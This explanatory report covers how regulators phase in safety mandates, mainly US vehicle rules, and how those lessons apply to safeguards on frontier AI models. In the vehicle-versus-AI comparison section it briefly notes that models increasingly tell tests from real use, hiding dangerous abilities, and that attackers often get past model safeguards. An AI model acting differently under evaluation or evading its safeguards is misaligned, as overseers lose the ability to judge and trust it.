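# Phase-in schedules for mandated safeguards in frontier AI models

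## What a phase-in schedule is and what counts as a safeguard on an AI model

A phase-in schedule sets the dates and steps by which a new legal requirement comes to apply to the products it covers. Governments use one when a rule is worth having soon but manufacturers cannot meet it in every product at once. US car safety regulators, for example, have set timetables for air bags, stability control, rear cameras and automatic braking. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States are now placing safety duties on the most capable AI models, and they face the same choices about when the duties take effect, which models they cover, and how to treat models already in use.

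### Why a safety rule does not bind everything at once

Electronic stability control, which automatically brakes individual wheels to stop a car from spinning out, shows the difficulty. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes and enforces US vehicle safety standards, made it compulsory in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007). The agency expected it to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle on the road had it, which was a strong reason to hurry. But carmakers had no plans to offer it on some models, and NHTSA judged that they could not redesign those in time for the first year. A few other vehicle lines were about to go out of production, so new tooling for them would have been largely wasted. The agency therefore phased in the requirement over three years of production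 and gave the smallest firms until the end.

The effective date is the day a rule becomes law, which for NHTSA's stability control rule was 5 June 2007. The compliance date is the later day from which products or firms must meet the rule. This was 1 September 2008 for a first share of new vehicles and 1 September 2011 for nearly all of them, so new cars without stability control remained legal for more than a year after the rule took effect. Lead time is the period from publication to the compliance date. NHTSA published the rule on 6 April 2007, which gave carmakers just under 17 months to prepare for the first step and about four years and five months for the last.

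Enforcement can also start later than the duties themselves. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was to start enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

NHTSA operates under a 1966 statute and issued its first Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) in February 1967. The U.S. Code, in *§ 30111. Standards*, requires each standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. By default, a standard takes effect between 180 days and one year after NHTSA issues it, but the agency can set another date if it publishes a good reason. As NHTSA restates in *Vehicle Identification Number (VIN) Requirements* (2022), a vehicle must, with certain exemptions, meet the standards in effect on the day it was built. Standards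 that take effect later do not apply to it, however long it stays on the road.

No official approves the design beforehand, either. NHTSA's handbook for newcomers, *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2025), explains that manufacturers certify their own vehicles, which is called self-certification. They must take reasonable care, and they risk a civil penalty of up to $27,168 for each violation. Under the alternative, type approval, a regulator or its agent tests and approves a design before anyone may sell it. NHTSA follows the test procedures in the US standards when it checks compliance, but it holds that manufacturers need not design their vehicles so that those tests can be performed on them.

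### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The same model can draft a contract, write software and answer chemistry questions, and other firms can build it into their own products. An early definition for regulators, from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), covers highly capable models that *could* have dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon. The word "could" matters because many of the duties they proposed fall due before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a statute and suggested using the amount of computing power used in training as a first approximation. Legislators have often done so.

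The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make such a model. They first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm corrects its mistakes by adjusting the strengths of its internal connections, known as weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers. Finally, developers combine the model with other software to make a system people can use. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

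Developers keep adjusting a model after its release by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data) and connecting it to new tools and databases, neither of which requires repeating pre-training. When a better model is ready, they can switch off the old one.

They can do so, at least, with a hosted model, which runs on servers that the developer or a contracted provider controls. Users reach it through a website or through an interface that lets their own software send it requests. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download and run wherever they like. Nobody can recall those copies, and whoever holds one can remove its safeguards more easily than they could with a hosted model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and report that modified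 open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

### Four kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that lowers the risk from a model. For scheduling, it is more useful to group safeguards by what a developer must change to add them than by the stage at which they apply, as writers often do. The developer may have to change the model, the software around it, the security of its weights, or the way the company runs.

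Developers build some safeguards into a model through training. They can filter hazardous material out of the pre-training data, so that the model never learns it, or train the model to refuse certain requests. The *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes limits on what a model knows from training that shapes how it responds. Developers cannot be sure of finding every harmful document in such large datasets, and dangerous knowledge can return through later fine-tuning or material that a user supplies. Bengio and colleagues read the early evidence as suggesting that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. Because filtering has to happen before pre-training, a developer who wants it for a model already in use must in effect train a new one.

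A second group of safeguards works around the model without changing its weights. Filters check inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous, monitoring detects patterns of misuse over time, and access limits reserve a model, or some of its abilities, for vetted users. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes all three. It is part of an EU code for general-purpose AI (GPAI) that developers may follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. One of its examples is widening access gradually as monitoring results come in. A developer can change these measures quickly on a hosted model, but someone running a downloaded copy can leave the filter out. Even on hosted models, the measures often fail. In tests of models released up to July 2025, skilled attackers got past the safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries.

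Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, so protecting them takes both standard and more specialized computer security. The same EU code calls for a developer to state which attackers, including insiders, it intends to keep out, and to defend the weights accordingly until it publishes or securely deletes them. The code exempts any model less capable than one people can already download, presumably because its theft would add little danger.

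Organisational safeguards apply to the company more than to the product. The best known are frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer describes the tests and protections it will apply as its models grow more capable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists several that companies issued or revised that year, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in April, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in May and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in September. At least 12 companies had such a framework by the end of 2025. Incident reporting is also an organisational safeguard. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, a developer that learns its model played a part in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure has two days to send the authorities a first report. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach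 and ten for a death. The code also calls for someone senior to monitor risk who does not also run research or product development.

### Where the comparison with cars holds, and where it strains

The record of vehicle regulation is relevant because AI regulators face a similar problem. In both industries, a limited number of firms design a complicated product that many people use, and some of the people it may harm never chose to use it. Protections also cost least when they are added at the design stage. A developer who learns of a data-filtering rule after pre-training has finished is in a similar position to a carmaker whose plans have no room for stability control.

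The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. Regulators have seen a similar problem with engине tests. In its stability control rule, NHTSA recalled that some heavy diesel engines had met emission standards in the laboratory but not on the highway.

The biggest difficulty in applying a vehicle phase-in schedule to AI models is deciding what to count. A carmaker builds vehicles one by one and can fit a device to some and not others. Even a carmaker that NHTSA classes as small can make just under 5,000 a year for the US market. A schedule can therefore clearly require the device on half of a year's cars. The same requirement for AI models would be unclear if a developer offered four and one of them handled nearly all the traffic. A regulator could count users or requests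 instead, but either measure would be new rather than borrowed from vehicle law.

Cars also stay in use much longer than leading AI models. A car may last fifteen or twenty years, so a rule for new cars takes a long time to reach most of the traffic, whereas developers replace their leading models within months. The EU code reflects this pace. It calls for a fresh risk report every six months on a developer's most capable models, but waives the update if a stronger model is less than a month away. Routine replacement may therefore partly solve the problem of older hosted models. Open-weight copies, however, don't wear out and nobody has to register them, so old versions can stay in use indefinitely.

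A developer can also change a hosted model for everyone at once, which no carmaker could do with a metal part in 2007. This speeds up both repairs and mistakes, and almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026. Design faults recur in cars too, but people who want to misuse a model can adapt to its safeguards in a way that a skid cannot adapt to brakes, and they can share whatever works. In one exercise that Bengio and colleagues describe, volunteers produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on AI safeguards. A model that met a standard in January may therefore fall short of it in June, even if the model hasn't changed, because people have found new ways to attack it.

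A mandate also has to define compliance. For stability control, NHTSA specified a steering manoeuvre and required the car's rotation to fall to 35 percent of its peak or less one second after the wheel returned to straight. AI evaluation has no test this well established, and good results before release do not reliably predict a model's behaviour afterwards. NHTSA also lacked a practical test for one of the two kinds of skid it wanted to prevent, so it required particular equipment instead.

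### The decisions every schedule must make

Whatever the product, the people who draw up a schedule have to settle the following.

1. Who is covered? The stability control rule went by vehicle type and weight. An AI rule has to separate frontier models from the rest; the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page, for example, confines the safety chapter to the small number of firms with the most advanced models.
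2. From when? The lead time has to be long enough for firms to do the work, and the public carries the risk while they do it.
3. In what steps? A regulator can stagger a duty by share of output, by size of firm or by part of the requirement. NHTSA used all three, leaving standard dashboard symbols for stability control until last. The four kinds of safeguard suggest a similar division for AI, since a company can appoint a risk officer sooner than it can retrain a model.
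4. What happens to existing products? The law can exempt them, which is called grandfathering, or require a retrofit, meaning that someone adds the safeguard to a product already in use. It can also order a recall, a duty to repair, replace or withdraw products because of a defect or non-compliance. US vehicle standards leave older cars alone by default.
5. Who checks, and at what point? The EU code has developers send a risk report to the Commission's AI Office by the time they release a model, with up to 15 business days' grace if the Office thinks they are acting in good faith. That is more than a US carmaker's own certificate, and a good deal less than type approval.

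## How yearly percentages and credits work in vehicle phase-ins

FMVSS 126, the 2007 stability control rule, let a carmaker keep selling some new cars without the system for three years if enough of its other cars had it. The required share rose each September. Much of the schedule's detail is about how to count that share, and the method significantly affects how many cars get the system and when.

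Stability control counters spins and also plowing out, when the front tyres lose grip and the car runs wide of the bend. It measures how fast the car is rotating and how far the driver has turned the steering wheel to work out whether the car is following the path the driver wants. If it isn't, the system applies the brakes and, if necessary, cuts engine power. NHTSA based the standard on systems that carmakers were already selling, so for many models they had to make an optional extra standard.

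### The yearly shares and how to count them

From 1 September 2008 to 31 August 2009, 55 percent of a manufacturer's light vehicles (those rated at up to 10,000 pounds fully loaded) had to comply. The share rose to 75 percent in September 2009 and 95 percent in September 2010. From 1 September 2011, every new light vehicle needed the system, except some that specialist firms had finished or altered.

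The percentages applied to each manufacturer separately, so a firm ahead of schedule could not make up for one that was behind. They did not apply to any particular model, so a firm could start with whichever models were easiest to equip. Consumers Union, a consumer group, had wanted sport utility vehicles to come first, then small cars, whose drivers tend to be younger, and larger sedans last. NHTSA declined because carmakers were already moving quickly on sport utility vehicles and it did not want to intervene in the details of their production plans.

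A manufacturer could apply the percentage to either its output in the current year or its average annual output over the three previous production years. Suppose a firm had averaged 1,000,000 vehicles and then built 1,200,000 in the first year of the phase-in. Using the average, it had to equip 550,000 vehicles with stability control, which is under 46 percent of what it actually built. A firm whose output had fallen to 800,000 would use the current year instead and have to equip 440,000. Using the average also lets a firm know its target before the year begins. With current output, it learns the exact number only after the year ends, when its report to NHTSA is nearly due.

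### Earning and spending credits

Each complying vehicle beyond the required number earned a carry-forward credit, which the manufacturer could spend on a shortfall in a later year of the phase-in. Take a firm that builds 1,000,000 vehicles every year and equips 70 percent of them in the first. It needs 550,000, so it has 150,000 to spare, and it might spend them like this:

| Production year (from September) | Required | Equipped | Credits earned or spent | Credits left |
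|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 550,000 (55%) | 700,000 | +150,000 | 150,000 |
| 2009 | 750,000 (75%) | 700,000 | −50,000 | 100,000 |
| 2010 | 950,000 (95%) | 850,000 | −100,000 | 0 |
| 2011 | 1,000,000 (all) | 1,000,000 | none allowed | none |

Over the first three years the firm has put stability control on 2,250,000 vehicles, the same number as if it had hit 55, 75 and 95 percent, but it has installed some of them earlier. At the end of the first year, 150,000 more of its vehicles have the system than the law required, and at the end of the second the surplus is 100,000, so the public benefits slightly. The firm benefits too, because it can wait until a model's next redesign to add the system. The last step is harder, though, because the firm has to go from 85 percent to 100 percent at once, while a firm without credits would have only five percentage points left.

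NHTSA stated in a footnote that manufacturers could not use credits to delay full compliance. The provisions for counting earlier vehicles cover only the three percentage years, so any credits a firm still held on 1 September 2011 could no longer be used. Firms also could not count a vehicle built in a later year towards an earlier year's percentage. The rule has no provision for selling credits to another manufacturer, but firms that had jointly produced a vehicle could agree by written contract which of them would count it.

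Manufacturers could also earn credits before the phase-in began, for any vehicle built from 5 June 2007 that they certified as complying. This gave them almost 15 months to build up a stock. The rule was generous, because early credits bring protection forward only if firms equip vehicles sooner in order to earn them, and about 29 percent of light vehicles from model year 2006 already had stability control. If the firm in the example had kept to that share throughout the early window, it would have entered the phase-in with about 360,000 credits for cars it was building anyway. It would then have needed 1,890,000 equipped vehicles over the next three years instead of 2,250,000, an average of 63 percent a year instead of 75.

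NHTSA offered the credits partly to encourage that. It also considered that buyers might turn away from sport utility vehicles, which were more likely to have the system, if fuel prices rose. A manufacturer could then fall below its required percentage because of its customers' choices, and saved credits would protect it.

### Later dates for some firms, and for the dashboard

Small manufacturers were exempt from the yearly percentages and only had to meet the final date of 1 September 2011. These firms often go a long time between redesigns. Yearly percentages would also suit them badly, since if a firm makes a single model, either all of its cars comply or none do.

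Final-stage manufacturers and alterers had until 1 September 2012 to comply. A final-stage manufacturer completes a vehicle that another firm began, for instance by mounting a specialised body on a truck chassis, while an alterer modifies a vehicle that its maker has already certified. NHTSA gave them the extra year under a policy it adopted in 2005, presumably because they must wait for the larger firms whose vehicles they work on.

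The remaining exception was for standard warning lights and labels. NHTSA had wanted every system to have a standard malfunction light from the start and, if the driver could switch the system off, a standard label and light for that too. The carmakers' trade associations replied that none of their members' systems fully met these requirements. Honda said it would have to redesign the instrument panel of every Honda and Acura, at a cost of more than $1 million, and Nissan asked for ten months to three years of extra time.

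Honda's bill was small compared with the $985 million a year that NHTSA expected the whole rule to cost. The bigger problem was that a car with a good stability control system but the wrong dashboard symbol would not have complied, so it would have earned no credits, and manufacturers were relying on credits to meet the early steps of the phase-in. NHTSA accepted that the safety benefit came from the system's performance. It let cars count as compliant without the required controls and lights until September 2011, when these became compulsory for most manufacturers all at once.

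### Why NHTSA made the ramp steeper

NHTSA's 2006 proposal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems*, had a gentler start, with shares of 30, 60 and 90 percent and the same end date. The first step would have required almost no change from the industry as a whole, which was already at 29 percent. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued that the schedule should be no slower than manufacturers' own plans. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wanted 40 percent, then 70, then every vehicle from September 2010, a year earlier than NHTSA proposed.

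In April 2006, NHTSA asked seven manufacturers how many vehicles with stability control they planned to build through model year 2012. The six that replied made about 87 percent of new light vehicles. The agency tested three possible schedules against their answers and chose the fastest it thought reasonable. It wanted to spare the models for which manufacturers had no plans to offer stability control, and to give manufacturers time to make the system standard where it had been optional. The resulting requirements, 55 percent in the first year and 75 percent in the second, were higher than Advocates had asked for. NHTSA kept the same end date because engineers have to tune stability control to each vehicle design, even when the basic technology is familiar.

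For the firm that builds a million vehicles a year, the change raised the three-year total from 1,800,000 equipped vehicles to 2,250,000. The real gain was smaller because manufacturers would have equipped many of the additional vehicles anyway. NHTSA thought most manufacturers could meet the first two steps with their existing plans and credits, and that the schedule would raise installation by only a few percentage points in any year.

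That estimate is hard to reconcile with another figure in the same rule: manufacturers planned to reach only 71 percent by model year 2011, when the requirement would be 95 percent. Credits would cover some of the gap. Manufacturers had also expanded their plans in the meantime. Ford announced in September 2006 that all its light vehicles would have the system by model year 2010. Even so, the early steps seem mainly to have held manufacturers to their existing plans, which was useful in case they changed their minds. The rule probably had most of its effect near the end of the phase-in, on models that would otherwise have gone without the system.

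### A slower ramp for side impacts

NHTSA was more cautious with another rule from the same year. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Protection in Interior Impact* (2007) added a new crash test to FMVSS 214, the side-impact standard. In the test, the vehicle goes sideways into a pole at up to 20 miles an hour and must protect dummies representing a mid-size man and a small woman. NHTSA expected manufacturers to meet the test with curtain air bags for the head and additional air bags for the chest. Less than nine months later, after manufacturers had petitioned for more time, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Protection in Interior Impact* (2008) delayed the start by a year and added a step to the phase-in.

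| Schedule | Starts in September | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control, as proposed in 2006 | 2008 | 30% | 60% | 90% | all | all |
| Stability control, final rule | 2008 | 55% | 75% | 95% | all | all |
| Side impact, 2007 | 2009 | 20% | 50% | 75% | all | all |
| Side impact, as amended in 2008 | 2010 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | all |

Under the amended schedule, nearly seven years passed between publication of the side-impact rule and full compliance for most vehicles. Convertibles had until 2015, and altered vehicles and those built in stages had until 2016. As with stability control, manufacturers could earn credits early but could not use them once the requirement applied to all vehicles. Unlike the side-impact schedule, the stability control percentages never changed, and they appear in the codified *Standard No. 126; Electronic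 stability control systems* (2014).

Side air bags were already fairly common in 2007. Carmakers had voluntarily committed in 2003 to design at least half of their new cars and light trucks to protect the head in a side crash by September 2007, and all of them by September 2009, with some exclusions. But NHTSA meant the pole test to go further than that commitment, and the air bags on the market varied widely in size and position. Some vehicles would pass as they were, while others needed wider bags or an added curtain. For stability control, by contrast, NHTSA had expected about 98 percent of existing systems to meet the performance requirements, according to Honda's comments on the proposal. A regulator setting the first step of a phase-in therefore needs to know how many products would pass the test, which may be far fewer than the number that have some version of the device.

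The sensors were also less mature. Toyota explained that the sensors detect a crash from sudden deceleration, and that a low-speed crash can resemble a slammed door. It pointed to a recall of Scion tC cars whose side air bags had gone off when someone shut a door hard. NHTSA responded by limiting the pole test to speeds between 16 and 20 miles an hour during the phase-in. Vehicles had to pass at any speed up to 20 only after the phase-in ended, so the most difficult part came last, as with the dashboard lights.

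### What sets the slope

Redesign cycles were probably the main reason for the length of the stability control phase-in. NHTSA expected most vehicle lines to go through some redesign within three to four years, and manufacturers could add the system as part of that work. Porsche, which keeps its models longer than most manufacturers, had not planned to change some warning lights until mid-2012. Engineers' time can also be a limit. Nissan asked NHTSA for a later start on side-impact requirements partly because it expected another rule, on preventing occupants from being ejected, to strain the same engineering staff.

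Cost alone does not explain how quickly a rule's yearly percentages rise. NHTSA estimated that the side-impact rule would cost an average of $33 a vehicle and $560 million a year. Stability control came to $58 a vehicle and $985 million a year, yet its percentages rose faster. The averages are low because many vehicles needed few or no changes. A car without anti-lock brakes, which stability control depends on, needed $479 of equipment. NHTSA was willing to set a faster schedule for stability control because it expected the system to save many more lives per dollar.

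Supplier capacity was not a constraint for stability control. No carmaker or parts maker told NHTSA that systems would run short, and the agency's forecast of small yearly increases also suggested that supply would be adequate. A high first-year percentage would be riskier for a device that few suppliers make, because every manufacturer would be ordering it at once.

### The vehicles a ramp leaves out

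During a phase-in, manufacturers sell both complying and non-complying new vehicles. Even without early credits, the firm in the example could lawfully build 750,000 vehicles without stability control between September 2008 and August 2011. Under the amended side-impact schedule, it could build 2,000,000 non-complying vehicles over four years. The difference in protection lasts as long as those vehicles stay on the road.

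A single compliance date, which NHTSA chose for its later automatic braking rule, avoids this mixture once the date arrives. But if the date is late enough for the model that takes longest to redesign, firms have no legal duty to equip the others before then. If the date is early, firms have to redesign some models at great expense or stop selling them.

During the stability control phase-in, buyers could not always tell whether a car had the system, because manufacturers sold it under various acronyms and trade names. Consumers Union asked for a common name. NHTSA thought this unnecessary, since every light vehicle would have the system by the end of the phase-in, but until then buyers had to check for themselves.

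## What the vehicle mandates achieved, and how fast

The yearly percentages in a phase-in set the share of new cars that must carry a device. The number of lives saved depends on how much the device lowers the risk in each car that has it and on how many cars on the road have it. Judging the mandate also requires an estimate of how many cars would have had the device without it. There is good evidence on the reduction in risk per car, but only limited evidence on what carmakers would have done without a mandate.

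### The effect in a car that has the device

No one has run a randomised trial of stability control on public roads, so evaluators compare vehicles that have it with vehicles that don't. Early buyers of vehicles with stability control mostly chose luxury cars and expensive sport utility vehicles, and they may have driven differently from everyone else. Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, dealt with this for NHTSA by comparing vehicles of the same model from before and after it gained stability control. He found 59 car models and 54 light truck models (pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles) that had made this switch. For each, he used at most the last three model years before the switch and the first three after it.

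To adjust for how much each group was on the road, he also counted fatal crashes that stability control could have done little to prevent, such as those in which the vehicle was standing still or another driver hit it from behind. The older versions of the cars had 353 fatal rollovers and 1,437 of these control crashes, and the newer versions had 98 and 986. The ratio of rollovers to control crashes fell from 0.2457 to 0.0994, a drop of 59.5 percent.

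| Fatal crashes, excluding those with pedestrians and cyclists | Reduction in cars (95% interval) | Reduction in light trucks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollovers with no earlier collision | 59.5% (48.7 to 68.1) | 74.0% (67.7 to 79.1) |
| Other single-vehicle crashes | 31.3% (22.1 to 39.4) | 45.5% (39.2 to 51.1) |
| All single-vehicle crashes | 37.8% (29.8 to 44.8) | 55.9% (49.6 to 61.4) |
| Multi-vehicle crashes, driver at fault | 16.1% (4.3 to 26.1) | 16.1% (7.8 to 23.7) |

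The main risk of bias is that a vehicle model may have changed in other ways when it gained stability control. Some light trucks gained rollover curtains, air bags that keep people inside a tumbling vehicle, in the same year. Kahane left 19 of them out of the rollover analysis, along with one car. A redesign that made a vehicle less top-heavy could still have biased the results. If stability control prevented even a few of the control crashes, the method instead understates its effect.

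These large percentages apply to the crashes that stability control is meant to prevent. Across all fatal crashes, NHTSA's 2007 evaluation found a reduction of 28 percent for light trucks and 14 percent for cars, though the reduction for cars could have been due to chance.

Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, extended the work from fatal crashes to all crashes that police recorded between 2013 and 2015. In these crashes, vehicles with stability control were 47.7 percent less likely to have rolled over. The interval is wide, from 16.1 to 67.3 percent, and the analysis excluded about half the records because they had no travel speed. The summary also gives 51.6 percent, which appears to be a mistake. The odds ratio was 0.516, so the odds were 48.4 percent lower.

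There is much more data on automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a driver fails to react to something ahead. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, matched carmakers' equipment records to police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Cars with the system ran into the vehicle in front 49 percent less often. The reduction was 46 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 percent for 2021 to 2023, so the technology improved while no standard required it. The reduction was only 9 percent for crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle.

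MITRE's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) calls the method quasi-induced exposure. Like the control group for stability control, it uses crashes that the device should not affect to estimate how much each group is on the road. If cars with automatic braking are hit from behind more often, using those crashes as the control overstates the benefit.

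The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, studied pickups using a different method and got a similar result. *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*, in FI Magazine, reports that pickups with automatic braking rear-ended other vehicles 43 percent less often per registered vehicle per year. That rate doesn't account for how much each truck is driven, so a lower rate could reflect less driving, but the two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the finding more credible.

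The evidence on rear cameras is more modest. IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* reports that they reduce the backing crashes that drivers and police record, and Jessica Cicchino's study for the institute estimated the reduction at about 17 percent. Most of these crashes cause little more than dents, but the rule was mainly meant to keep drivers from backing over small children. Those deaths are too few for an equally firm estimate of the cameras' effect.

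### Half a century of equipment

Kahane (2015) combined NHTSA's evaluations in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* and estimated that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012, including 27,621 in 2012.

The calculation works backwards from actual deaths. If seat belts cut the risk of dying by 45 percent, then 100 deaths among people wearing belts imply that about 182 people (100 ÷ (1 − 0.45)) were in crashes that would have killed them without belts, and that 82 of them survived. The model repeats this step for each device, from the newest to the oldest, until every car is back at the safety level of the 1950s. Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved, frontal air bags for 42,856, and stability control, which was still new in 2012, for 6,169.

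The total rests on the assumption that people would have driven just as much, and in the same way, in less safe cars. Kahane concedes that this is doubtful. If occupant deaths had climbed towards 61,000 a year, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, and some people would have stayed at home on Saturday nights. The figure is therefore better evidence of how much protection the equipment gave than of how many people would have died without it.

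Lives saved rose fastest in the series between 1984 and 1988, from 4,835 to 11,292, mainly because states passed laws requiring people to fasten the seat belts already in their cars.

### How long a device takes to reach the road

The share of vehicles on the road that have a device in year *t* is

E(t) = Σ f(m) × w(m, t)

where f(m) is the share of model year *m* that left the factory with the device, and w(m, t) is that model year's share of all vehicles on the road in year *t*. The sum runs over every model year still in use.

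In a hypothetical fleet of constant size where every car lasts exactly 15 years, each model year makes up one fifteenth of the total. If no cars have stability control at the start and carmakers follow the phase-in percentages exactly, (0.55 + 0.75 + 0.95) ÷ 15, or 15 percent, of the cars on the road have it after three years. The table compares this schedule with two rules that have a single compliance date.

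| End of year | 55%, 75%, 95%, then all | All new cars from year 1 | None until year 4, then all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 6.7% | 0% |
| 3 | 15.0% | 20.0% | 0% |
| 8 | 48.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 61.7% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| 15 | 95.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ramp puts the device on an extra 15 percent of the fleet compared with waiting until year 4, and this advantage lasts for twelve years. Over the same period, coverage is five percentage points lower than if every new car had been equipped from the start. Delaying the whole ramp by a year would lower coverage by 6.7 points, so for a product that lasts this long, a year's delay reduces coverage more than the gradual phase-in does.

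Real fleets turn over more slowly. Kahane lists the share of new cars with stability control for every model year, including 0.3 percent in 1998, 36 percent in 2009, 75 percent in 2010 and 100 percent in 2012. With these figures and the simplified 15-year fleet, the formula gives 28.6 percent of cars on the road in 2012, while his own estimate is 20.4 percent. Many cars last longer than 15 years, and Americans had bought fewer new cars in the recession, so the model years in which stability control was most common had fewer cars.

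The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS affiliate, makes forecasts from vehicle registrations and carmakers' data. HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) notes that a new feature typically needs decades to reach most vehicles. According to the institute's figures in Automotive Fleet, stability control took 16 years to reach a quarter of vehicles and would reach half after 20 years and 95 percent after 34. Counting from the first cars of model year 1998, it would reach 95 percent in about 2032, some 24 years after the phase-in began, compared with 15 years in the worked example.

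Later devices are on a similar path. Automotive Fleet reported that HLDI expected 95 percent of vehicles to have rear cameras in 2039 and automatic braking in 2045, though mandates and safety ratings could speed this up. Rear cameras became compulsory on all new light vehicles in 2018, so on that forecast it would take about two decades to reach 95 percent even with a mandate.

The number of lives a safety system saves each year rises with the share of vehicles that have it. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011-2015* estimates that the system saved 896 lives in 2011 and 1,949 in 2015. The annual total more than doubled mostly because more vehicles had the system.

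These figures also allow a rough check on NHTSA's original forecast that a fully equipped fleet would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year. For 2012, when about 21 percent of vehicles on the road were equipped, the agency has published two estimates of lives saved, 1,225 and 1,362. Scaling these up to the whole fleet gives roughly 5,800 to 6,500. This is probably too high, since new cars cover more miles than old ones, but it suggests that the lower end of the forecast was about right.

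### How much of this the rules caused

To isolate the effect of a mandate, the formula needs one more term. If g(m) is the share of model year *m* that carmakers would have equipped without a rule, the rule's contribution to the equipped share is

Σ [f(m) − g(m)] × w(m, t)

We have to estimate g(m), the share of model year m vehicles that would have had the safeguard without the rule, because only the actual share, f(m), can be observed. For stability control, the best evidence is that manufacturers had planned to include it in 71 percent of model year 2011 vehicles. If they had never gone beyond that, the rule would eventually account for stability control in 29 of every 100 vehicles on the road. If competition had led them to reach 100 percent a few years later, the rule only sped up adoption in the remaining vehicles, and its contribution shrinks as those model years are scrapped. The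 share of new cars with stability control rose from 36 to 75 percent in the second year of the phase-in, but the rule can't be credited with the whole increase because some of it was already in the plans of Ford and other carmakers.

The stability control rule probably mattered most to people who bought cheaper vehicles. Kahane notes that the technology didn't reach most new vehicles, including inexpensive cars and pickups, until model year 2010.

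Of the 613,501 lives saved, Kahane attributes 547,938 to equipment under standards in force and 65,563 to voluntary improvements. This split follows the legal status of the equipment, so it doesn't show how many lives the mandates themselves saved. Kahane credits a standard with everything carmakers fitted after its phase-in began, even equipment that they would have fitted anyway or that performed far better than the law required. He counts a device as voluntary if a carmaker fitted it early because it expected a rule. Webb likewise states that her study measures stability control systems, not the standard that requires them.

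Carmakers fitted automatic braking under a voluntary pledge, and the federal rule does not bind them until 2029, or 2031 if NHTSA gets the extension it announced in November, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Compliance with the rule cannot explain any of the 49 percent reduction, although the prospect of regulation may have encouraged the pledge. NHTSA projects that the rule will save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. Since nearly all new vehicles already have some form of automatic braking, most of that gain would have to come from the better systems the rule requires, which must detect pedestrians in the dark and avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour.

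### The air bags that killed children

A mandate spreads a design's faults along with its benefits. NHTSA's investigators attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal air bags that inflated in low-speed crashes, most of them otherwise survivable. Most of the dead were children, including infants in rear-facing seats and many others who were unbelted or wearing a belt in the wrong position. Short drivers who sat close to the steering wheel also died. Nearly nine in ten deaths happened in vehicles from before model year 1998.

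The test was part of the cause. FMVSS 208, the standard for protecting occupants in a crash, required a car to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash into a barrier. The airbag had to fill the space in front of the dummy before the dummy moved through it, so carmakers used powerful inflators. A child who had slid forward under braking, or an infant seat a few inches from the dashboard, took the force of the inflation directly. The standard had no matching test with a dummy the size of a child or a small woman.

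Carmakers installed passenger air bags faster than evidence of their harm accumulated. Kahane's figures show them in 12 percent of new cars in model year 1993 and 89 percent in 1995. By the time NHTSA ordered stronger warning labels in late 1996, almost every new car had a passenger air bag.

The agency then moved fairly quickly. In 1997 it let carmakers certify their air bags with a gentler sled test, which allowed them to reduce the inflators' power, and later that year it allowed some owners to have an on-off switch fitted. The redesigned bags were in 80 percent of new cars in model year 1998 and 98 percent in 1999. A rule in 2000 added child and small-woman dummies to the crash tests and required bags that stay off, or inflate more gently, when a small person is in front of them. This rule had its own phase-in period, and such bags were in 13 percent of new cars in model year 2004 and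 in all of them by 2007.

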